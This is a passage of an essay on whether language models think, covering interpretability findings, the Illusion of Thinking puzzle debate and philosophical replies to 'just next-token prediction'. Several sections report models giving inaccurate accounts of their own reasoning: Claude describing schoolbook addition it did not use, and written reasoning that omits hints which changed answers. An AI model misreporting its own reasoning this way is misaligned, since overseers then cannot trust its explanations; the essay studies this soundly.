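Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's next line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of that next line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, because it writes one token at a time.

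The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording to lead up to "habit". They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the matching word. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became a line about a green meadow.

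In the carrot poem, the researchers also tried steering the model towards "green" at each token in turn, and only the attempt at the line break had any effect. So the model chose the rhyme there, then wrote a line that would end with it. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan.

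### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a way that few people would. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught at school, writing that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But they found that the model had used the same estimate and last-digit features in that conversation as before. They explain that the model learns to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but adds by whatever method training happened to produce. Nothing ensures that its description matches its method.

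The model also uses its unusual method of addition outside arithmetic problems. The feature that adds 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts when an observation ends. It is also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model works out the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence of a general ability than a correct answer to "36 + 59", because a stored answer to that sum would not help the model date a journal.

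### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

In the addition example, the model explained its answer afterwards, but reasoning models write before they answer, so what they write can affect the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, on a simple task with many steps, models could complete only a few steps in one turn without written reasoning. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. On tasks this long, the written reasoning clearly contributes to the answer.

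A model's written reasoning may omit what decided its answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which discusses the same research as the Dallas experiment, describes a mathematics problem in which Claude settled on the final number and then found steps that led to it. Someone who read only the steps would wrongly conclude that Claude had used them to reach the number.

In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

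The experiment shows that a plausible written argument is weak evidence that the model reached its answer by that argument. But these rates don't mean that most written reasoning is made up. A hint lets a model answer without working through the question, so its answer depends little on the written steps. The steps matter much more when the model needs to write down intermediate results to solve the problem.

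### From a failure to a missing ability

Many sceptics rely on mistakes rather than on what happens inside a model. Grzankowski and colleagues call their argument the robustness strategy and set it out as follows:

1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one such task.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

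If a model fails a new task, we should only become less confident that it has the ability being tested, and not even that if something other than a lack of ability explains the failure equally well. It is also hard to decide how different the new task has to be. If researchers change only the names in a familiar problem, the model may still be using a remembered solution. But people also do better on problems that resemble ones they have seen, so we can't require a model to solve completely new problems if we don't require that of people.

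### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument of this kind came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules. Puzzles also reduced the risk that a model had seen the exact problem in training, as it may have done with published mathematics questions. The researchers chose four:

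- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg on the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
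- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and each had 25 attempts at every size of puzzle. On easy puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek without written reasoning did about as well as the reasoning versions, or better. Written reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255.

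Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Even when given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, they collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise. If that is right, the models would do badly on a functional definition such as Gilestro's, which requires success in new environments.

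Their best evidence for this is where the mistakes occurred. With ten disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve disks it went wrong before move 50. We would not expect a system that reliably followed one method to fail earlier just because the puzzle was larger. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which need 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This would explain why a short puzzle could be harder for Claude than a long one.

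Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* argues from these results that such models have little chance of reaching general intelligence, since the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi by computer in 1957. It acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but argues that we invented computers to do such tedious work. This is a fair complaint about a product but a weaker argument about thinking, because people can think even though they are less reliable than calculators at arithmetic.

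### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Lawsen pointed to a replication in which a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

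Output limits explain less than this suggests. By Lawsen's estimate, each move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550, and the models could write up to 64,000. Lawsen accepts that they collapsed well before reaching that limit and suggests that they stopped writing too soon. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to struggle at around eight disks. The program for 15 disks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive solution appears in many programming textbooks. A model that can write the program may still be unable to carry out the steps itself.

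Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing results is much stronger. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. That solution is long but easy to find, since one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. But Claude also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that does have a solution, so Lawsen's objection doesn't explain that failure.

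### How later models do

Later models can solve harder puzzles before their accuracy collapses. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems by itself and 91% as part of a system of planning agents. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, and both could solve much harder puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet could.

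The models' abilities were still uneven. None solved a Sudoku above the easiest level. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at the highest level, but it failed early on puzzles with many interlocking constraints. An answer in the wrong format counted as a failure, but formatting can hardly explain why the same model did so well on one puzzle and so badly on another.

We can't tell whether a model was reasoning from how suddenly its accuracy collapses as puzzles grow. Utsho and colleagues proposed that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while a sudden collapse would be a sign of pattern matching. But their formula predicts a sudden collapse even for a model that uses the right method and occasionally slips. If it gets each move right with probability p, it gets all L moves right with probability pᴸ. Every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a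 model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed account of such slips. In their view, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up over a long, repetitive task until they push the model to a wrong token. They predict the accuracy a as

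a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a small noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible kinds of wrong answer, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. If q is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy would be 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses, though they also found some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

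### Random slips and hard steps

If a model's mistakes are random, asking it several times and taking a vote should remove most of them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi. Their program asked for each move in a separate call, and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

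1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model is right 99% of the time and a move needs a lead of four votes to be chosen, the system would choose a wrong move only about once in 100 million. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models that hadn't been trained to write long reasoning. The program divided up the work, so the achievement belongs to the whole system, not just the model. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the models failed at eight disks because they couldn't work out the next move.

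Voting works much less well for Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the correct strategy and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right at most positions, but at a few it was wrong more than half the time. Extra votes don't help at those positions, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The positions that caused trouble also differed from one model to another, so they aren't simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

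Pushkin and Abbé then let the models work out eight moves ahead whenever their votes disagreed, and combined the predictions. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, up from 11. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of its attempts with 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves. Looking ahead probably helps because a bad move leads to a contradiction that the model can notice and correct. The models could therefore handle many of the hard positions, but not reliably when they had to choose a move without looking ahead.

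### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge and abilities someone has, from performance, what they do at a given time. A tired speaker may muddle a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues apply this distinction to language models that miscount the r's in "strawberry". Because a model receives tokens and not letters, they compare the mistake to a problem with perception.

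Models' mistakes on the surgeon riddle are harder to excuse, because the text contained all the information they needed. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash or the surgeon was explicitly a man. Some users concluded that the models were only repeating what they had read.

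People make a similar mistake. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that Noah built it. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly, though they admit that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle than models are. The Moses illusion doesn't show that people can't reason about the Bible, so the surgeon riddle can't by itself show that a model can't reason about families. It does show that the model didn't reason about them on that occasion, even if its answer sounded sensible.

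A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model had what it needed to succeed and still fails after we remove other likely causes. An examiner could put spaces between the letters of "strawberry", which usually makes them separate tokens. If the model then counts correctly, the input caused the earlier failure, but if it still fails, it may well be unable to count letters. In the surgeon riddle, the examiner could first ask who died in the crash. A model that names the mother and then says she is the surgeon has done worse than someone who overlooks the name Moses.

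What a failure shows also depends on the claim being tested. O4-mini's repeated choice of the same wrong move, despite having the rules and the strategy, is good evidence that it can't apply the strategy at that position in one step. It is little evidence about the many positions where the model is nearly always right. The Apple experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure, even when they were given it. They could write down every move, so they had less reason to lose track than a person solving an eight-disk puzzle in her head.

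## Does "it is just predicting the next word" show that a model does not think?

A language model does produce every answer by predicting the next word, or more precisely, by assigning probabilities to the next token. Many sceptics conclude that it can't be thinking, whatever goes on inside it and however hard the puzzles it solves, so none of these experiments could matter. That follows only if nothing that predicts the next token could also be thinking, which needs an argument.

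### The argument in three steps

People say similar things about a model's parts, for example that it is only multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). These are reductive arguments, and they usually have this form:

1. X consists only of Ys.
2. No Y has property P.
3. So X doesn't have property P.

A language model consists only of arithmetical operations, and no single operation thinks, but it doesn't follow that the model doesn't think. A brain consists only of cells, and no single cell thinks, so the same reasoning would show that brains don't think either.

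The argument needs a further premise, that a whole can have a property only if one of its parts has it. This holds for some properties, such as containing lead. A wall made only of bricks contains no lead if none of the bricks do. But it doesn't hold for weight, since a wall can weigh a tonne although no brick does. Thinking seems to be more like weight, because a brain apparently thinks although no single neuron does.

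Someone who believes that the soul does our thinking can apply the premise to brains and models alike. A sceptic who wants to exempt brains needs a narrower premise, such as that nothing made of arithmetical operations can think. This premise makes the argument valid, but it is the claim in dispute. The sceptic still has to explain why arithmetic prevents thought when electrical and chemical signals between cells don't. With the Chinese Room, Searle goes beyond a reductive argument and tries to explain the difference, arguing that programs deal only with the form of symbols.

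Predicting the next word is what the whole model does, so the slogan needs the premise that predicting the next word isn't thinking to conclude that the model doesn't think. That premise is weak, because a prediction can take any amount of work. Suppose the solution to a new knights-and-knaves puzzle ends with "So Ana is a". To predict the next word reliably, a system has to work out whether Ana is a knight or a knave. A student in an exam also only writes one word after another, and this doesn't tell us whether she is thinking or copying from her neighbour.

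"Just predicting the next word" is an even less informative description when the model runs as an agent. Lin accepts that language models work by predicting the next token, but points out that when a model runs in a loop with tools, predicting tokens can amount to choosing actions. If the next tokens are a command to delete a file, calling them a prediction leaves out the most important fact about them, which is that they can cause the file to be deleted.

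### From Leibniz's mill to "Justaism"

In 1714, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until they could walk into it as if into a mill. They would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* calls this his most famous argument against materialism, the view that everything about us is physical. Leibniz applied the argument consistently, concluding that perception can't belong to any machine, including the human body, and must belong to a simple substance without parts.

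The mill illustrates well how hard it is to see a mind in a mechanism. But if perception depended on how all the parts worked together, a visitor looking at them one by one would miss it, just as someone walking through a giant chess computer wouldn't see a threat to the queen.

The British physicist Donald MacKay discussed this kind of mistake in a 1952 lecture. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) also imagined a machine much like a language model. It was a typewriter with a key for each of 5,000 words. It would strike keys at random, but with higher probabilities for words that made sense after the preceding ones, such as names of food after "eaten my". He suggested that the machine could learn these probabilities itself from a large supply of English text.

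MacKay didn't conclude that such machines would have minds, and he gave the old Scots verdict of "not proven" on whether an artificial personality could ever be fully human. But he thought it was a mistake to ask whether a mass of wireless valves could fall in love, because it is the person who falls in love, not the nerve cells. To compare like with like, we should compare the valves with what a surgeon sees on the operating table.

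MacKay's general advice was to accept that a physical description might leave nothing out, but to deny that it is the only true description. We can describe everything on a blackboard as chalk marks, and also as a proof in algebra. Someone who calls it "nothing but" chalk marks assumes without argument that the first description rules out the second. A later *Letter to the Editor* credits MacKay with coining the name "nothing buttery" for this assumption.

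In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the modern name "Justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism") for the habit of dismissing GPT as "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator, gigantic autocomplete or stochastic parrot. Someone once told him that GPT doesn't interpret sentences but only seems to interpret them. Aaronson replied that in that case it wouldn't change civilisation but would only seem to. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that AI won't matter, but it doesn't show that GPT interprets anything. Aaronson himself says that what AI will be able to do and whether it will truly think are separate questions.

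Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, distinguish the objection that a model is just a next-token predictor from the objection that it is just a machine. The strongest form of the second objection holds that cognition is human by definition. Hussain and colleagues admit that this makes the argument valid, but they think the definition is too restrictive to be useful. Researchers who study animals found it helpful to extend words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" beyond humans, which a similar definition could have ruled out.

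Some people use the word "just" without making a reductive argument. Shanahan once wrote that a bare model doesn't really know anything "because all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and readers took him to mean that systems built on such models couldn't have beliefs. He has since said that he didn't intend "just", "really" and "literally" to make a metaphysical claim. He also regrets writing that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. He would now say "cast as", which leaves open whether a system that performs them is intelligent.

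### Four ways to explain thought away

A more careful sceptic doesn't claim that the description of a model logically rules out thought. Instead, the sceptic argues that facts about the model undermine our evidence that it thinks. Grzankowski and colleagues divide these arguments in two ways. Some appeal to how the model was trained and others to how it works. Some say that thought is superfluous, meaning that we can explain the behaviour without it, while others say that the facts exclude it. This gives four kinds of argument:

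| | Thought is superfluous | Thought is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model says it has feelings because its training text is full of people saying so. We needn't suppose that it has any. | A model can't understand language, because its training never involved working out what other speakers meant. |
| Mechanism | When a model seems to assert something, it has successfully predicted the next token. We needn't suppose that it believes what it wrote. | A model can't feel pain, because it only multiplies matrices and pain requires a body. |

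An argument that we don't need thought to explain what a model does must pass two tests. First, the simpler explanation must be incompatible with the one that appeals to thought. Second, it must be the better explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that passing both tests is harder than sceptics usually realise, though they don't claim it's impossible.

Many explanations fail the first test because they describe the same event at a different level. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. A complete account of her nerve cells and muscles would also explain why her hand closed on the handle, but it wouldn't show that she lacked that belief. Similarly, a model's matrix multiplications may be how it carries out an inference.

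Some philosophers think that the two explanations of the umbrella compete. They ask what her belief could contribute if the nerve cells are enough to move her hand. This is a serious problem in the philosophy of mind, but it doesn't help a sceptic who wants to treat models differently from people, because if it shows that a model's beliefs have no effect, it shows the same about hers.

Facts about training are often compatible with mental explanations too. If a boy practises addition only to earn gold stars from his teacher, the stars may fully explain why he practised, but he can still add. Similarly, training a model to predict text reinforces whatever helps it predict, which may include reasoning.

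The second test is about more than simplicity, because assuming less is a reason to prefer an explanation without beliefs only if it is otherwise as good as one with them. Grzankowski and colleagues use the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can keep track of what another person believes. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The model is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. If it says "in the basket" because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should also answer correctly when the story is about a letter and two drawers. The explanation "it predicts the next token" fits equally well whether the model succeeds or fails on the new story.

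Next-token prediction doesn't imply that small changes to the story will confuse the model, though sceptics sometimes reply that it does. A model might predict tokens by matching superficial patterns or by keeping track of what Sally knows. The sceptics' prediction comes from the more specific hypothesis that the model is matching patterns. That is a good hypothesis, and researchers can test it by changing the story.

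### The octopus and the parrot

Anyone who argues that predicting the next word rules out thought has to say what a model lacks and why that matters. Bender and Koller (2020) do both in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses e to get across. If e is "Open the window!", i might be the speaker's wish that the listener open it. Understanding means getting from e to i. A system trained only to predict text is given many e's but never an i, so they conclude that it can't learn which go together.

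They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't try the design. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A wrote about similar-sounding things. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. A begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say that this request would expose the octopus.

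Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller had considered whether enough text might make this possible. They argued that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that learns general rules doesn't need to store every reply, just as someone who has learned to add doesn't need to memorise every sum. Success with new practical problems is therefore evidence against their prediction that such a system would eventually fail, but not against their definition, under which a system could give excellent advice without understanding any of it.

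The argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text, and they allow that other data might teach a system some meaning. In another of their examples, a model is trained on a huge amount of code in the programming language Java, without seeing what any program does, and then has to run one. They call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training data connects a program to its results. But they accept that real collections of code contain tests that pair inputs with outputs, from which a suitably equipped learner could perhaps work out what Java means. Today's chatbots are fine-tuned with rewards that depend on what a program does or what a person wanted, so the argument doesn't apply to them without changes.

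The argument is also about meaning, and it applies to thought only if thinking requires meaning of this kind. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit, but it might still work out from A's messages that if every catapult with a longer arm threw farther, the next one probably would too. Searle and defenders of representational definitions disagree about whether that would be a thought about catapults or only a manipulation of symbols.

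The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The phrase describes a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to their meaning. The paper says that a model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

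Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this last fact doesn't establish the others. A model might learn to represent what writers intend because doing so helps it predict what they write. Training on human feedback makes this especially plausible. The critics would have to show that no such representation exists, which is very hard. The Texas and California experiment is also a problem for the critics, because it suggests that Claude had at least a small part of a world model.

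The argument that a chatbot can't feel pain because it has no body has a different weakness, because cognitive scientists disagree about whether consciousness needs a body. Until they settle this, the argument shows only that if one contested theory is right, models can't feel pain.

### Next-child producers

Hussain and colleagues object to the bare claim that a system with a training goal as simple as predicting the next word can't be doing anything as complex as thinking. By that standard, they say, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution shaped us entirely by how successfully our ancestors passed on their genes. They reject this view of humans and use it to show that a simple goal can produce a complicated system. They don't accuse Bender and Koller of Justaism, because the two use the octopus argument to explain what they think models lack.

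The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, says the mistake is to confuse the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but someone doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about sex or how a good mark might eventually lead to a family. A monk can even use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to decide never to reproduce. Likewise, training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that its internal processes consist of working out which token usually comes next.

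Alexander admits that the comparison is "slightly off". Evolution corresponds better to the AI companies, which design the learning procedure, than to next-token prediction, which is the procedure itself. He finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child who hears "three plus three is" can best predict the teacher's next word by knowing how to add. If the theory is right, people are next-sensation predictors in much the same way as models are next-token predictors.

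Predictive coding is one of several theories of the brain, so it would be risky to rest the whole reply to the sceptic on it. The evolutionary example is enough to show that we can't infer what a system does inside from the goal that shaped it, so we have to examine the system itself.

### Knowing when to break a line

As an example of looking inside a model, Alexander cites a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line. Many texts in a model's training data, such as old emails, have lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such a text, the model has to account for whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, not the visual layout that lets people see when they are running out of room.

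*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which lines hold about 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters with the words "element with atomic number 50, also called". The next word, "tin", fits because it and the space before it bring the line to 46. If the atomic number is 13 instead, the next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51. The model should then start a new line first, and it does.

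Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens to keep track of its position in the line. It represents the possible positions along a twisting curve in six dimensions. This takes far fewer dimensions than giving each of 150 positions its own, and keeps the positions more distinct than a single dimension would. The model represents the width of the line on a similar curve. Parts of its attention mechanism rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when a certain number of characters remain. The model then compares this number with the length of the word it is about to write.

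When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. When they replaced the state for 42 characters with the average state for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether the line would break. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting and cause the model to make mistakes. Nobody could have predicted those mistakes just from knowing that the model predicts tokens.

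Training on prediction alone can produce this kind of counter. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how a small network learned to break lines. Early in training, removing the dimensions that would later hold the count made no difference. The network began to predict line breaks accurately at about the time the counting curve appeared, and it relied on the curve increasingly from then on.

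The curve may not be the whole mechanism, at least in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that a helix accounted for 69% of the variation in how one model represented counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. Removing the helix increased errors on wider lines but had little effect on lines of ordinary width, which suggests that the model had another way of handling those.

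Deciding where to break a line is purely a next-token prediction task, and the model does it by measuring, comparing and planning a word ahead. This is strong evidence that prediction can involve more than knowing which words usually follow which. It is much weaker evidence that the model thinks, because a word processor also counts characters, and Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's ability to perception.

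### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The comparison with evolution shows that a simple goal can produce thought. But the first of our ancestors to reason couldn't have been imitating the reasoning of others, because there wasn't any. A language model learns from billions of pages that contain human reasoning, so when it makes a clever remark, we have to consider whether it is repeating or adapting someone else's.

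People also learn language differently from models. Bender and Koller cite research on Dutch children who chose to watch German television and didn't learn German from it. In another study, babies in English-speaking families learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart by spending time with a Mandarin speaker, but not by watching one on television. Children seem to need someone paying attention to the same things they are. This is good evidence about how humans acquire language, but it doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring it.

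The two kinds of learner also predict different things. A toddler who expects a cup to stay in mid-air when she lets go of it sees it fall, whereas a model's wrong prediction during pretraining shows only that someone wrote a different word. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models learn the compressed picture of the world that humans use, not the world itself. If so, a model may inherit mistakes that all its sources share, with no way to detect them until it can run code, look at images or do experiments.

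Hussain and colleagues concede that humans may have evolved in a richer environment than internet text, and that competition for food and other resources may have encouraged thinking in ways that prediction doesn't. But they also see a reason to expect similarities between models and humans. People wrote the training text for their own purposes, such as persuading someone or solving a problem. A model that represents those purposes can predict the text better, so training might push it towards human ways of pursuing goals.

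All these differences could affect how well a model thinks, or what it can think about. To show that it doesn't think at all, a sceptic would need to explain why one of them makes thought impossible. Alexander overstates the similarity when he suggests that, in both humans and AIs, the processes that prediction creates "look like good, normal thinking". Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 doesn't look much like the way people normally do arithmetic, and similar training goals don't guarantee similar results.

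### When the simpler explanation wins

Reductive explanations are sometimes right. In later work, MacKay discussed the old belief that a child was born with a hare-lip because a hare had crossed the mother's path. Genetics replaces this explanation rather than adding a second, equally valid description of the hare's influence, because the child's lip would have been the same if the hare had not crossed her path. A written message is different, since we can't change what it says without changing the marks on the page.

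In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or stood where Hans couldn't see him. Questioners unknowingly made tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when he saw them. This explanation competes with the idea that Hans could add, because it attributes his answers to the questioner. It is also the better explanation, because it predicts when he would fail.

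ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words and turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed a sentence beginning with "I am", it could ask how long they had been that way. Some users became attached to it, but the rule completely explains its apparent sympathy. ELIZA would ask the same question in response to a nonsensical statement such as "I am a Tuesday". Similarly, the way Block's imaginary lookup machine works explains its apparent intelligence, although its replies never reveal the mechanism as ELIZA's do.

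Grzankowski and colleagues think that one argument of this kind probably succeeds against language models. The training text is full of people's reports of pain, joy and boredom, so a model that learned to continue such text would produce similar reports whether or not it felt anything. This explanation assumes less than the idea that the model is describing its own experience, so the reports are poor evidence that it has feelings. They aren't evidence that it lacks feelings either, since a model with feelings would have learned to write the same sentences.

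The text is full of reasoning too, so the same argument rules out some of the evidence that models reason, such as Claude's false description of how it had added 36 and 59. But correct answers to new problems are different, because a model can imitate someone who says "I'm in pain" with the words alone, while to imitate someone who gets new sums right, it needs some way of getting them right. That way could be an unimpressive trick, as it was with Hans, but then the sceptic has to say what the trick is, and we can check whether the model fails on problems where the trick wouldn't work.

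Sceptics often attribute a language model's apparent thinking to memory. Hussain and colleagues reply that they rarely measure how much a model relies on memorised material, or explain why using memory would rule out thinking.

### Four ways to add 36 and 59

Suppose a calculator, a table of sums, a language model and a person each give 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, and someone claims that all four understand addition. We can test this claim for each one by finding the simplest explanation that is specific enough to predict how it will respond to new questions, then checking whether the claim that it understands addition correctly predicts anything more.

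| | A simpler explanation | What happens with new questions | Does "it understands addition" still help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Its circuits add binary digits | It gets new sums right, but can't use one to decide whether 90 chairs are enough for 36 adults and 59 children | No, the circuits predict both |
| Table of every sum up to 99 + 99 | It prints one of 10,000 stored answers | It has no answer to 100 + 1 | No, the list predicts this |
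| Language model | It predicts the next token | It can answer the question about chairs, and it uses addition to date a journal | Yes, because the simpler explanation predicts neither |
| Person | Her nerve cells send one another signals | She can answer the question about chairs and explain how she did it | Yes, for the same reason |

The row for the language model may look unfair to the sceptic, because Lindsey and colleagues found a much more specific explanation, in which the model combines a rough estimate with the last digit. For the bare sum, this may make talk of understanding as unnecessary as it is for the calculator. But the model also has to recognise that a story about chairs calls for addition and work out what the result means for the guests. "It understands addition" is a convenient summary of these abilities, and it would be wrong if the model had some of them without the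 others, for instance if it could add chairs but not tables. A complete account of the woman's brain would also explain each of her answers without using the word "understand", and we would still use the word for her.

The conclusion can be different for other claims. If the language model wrote that it enjoyed the sum, its training text would be enough to explain why it wrote that. We treat the woman's report differently, partly because we are built like her and know that we sometimes enjoy things.

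A person could reject every reductive argument in this debate and still doubt that models think. The test shows only that we can't dismiss the idea by describing the model in simpler terms. The idea still needs evidence of its own. Gottlieb and colleagues, for example, reject the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument from rationality that language models don't think. But they suggest that if models do think, they probably do it only by association, with one thought calling up another as "salt" calls up "pepper", and not because the first is a reason for the second.

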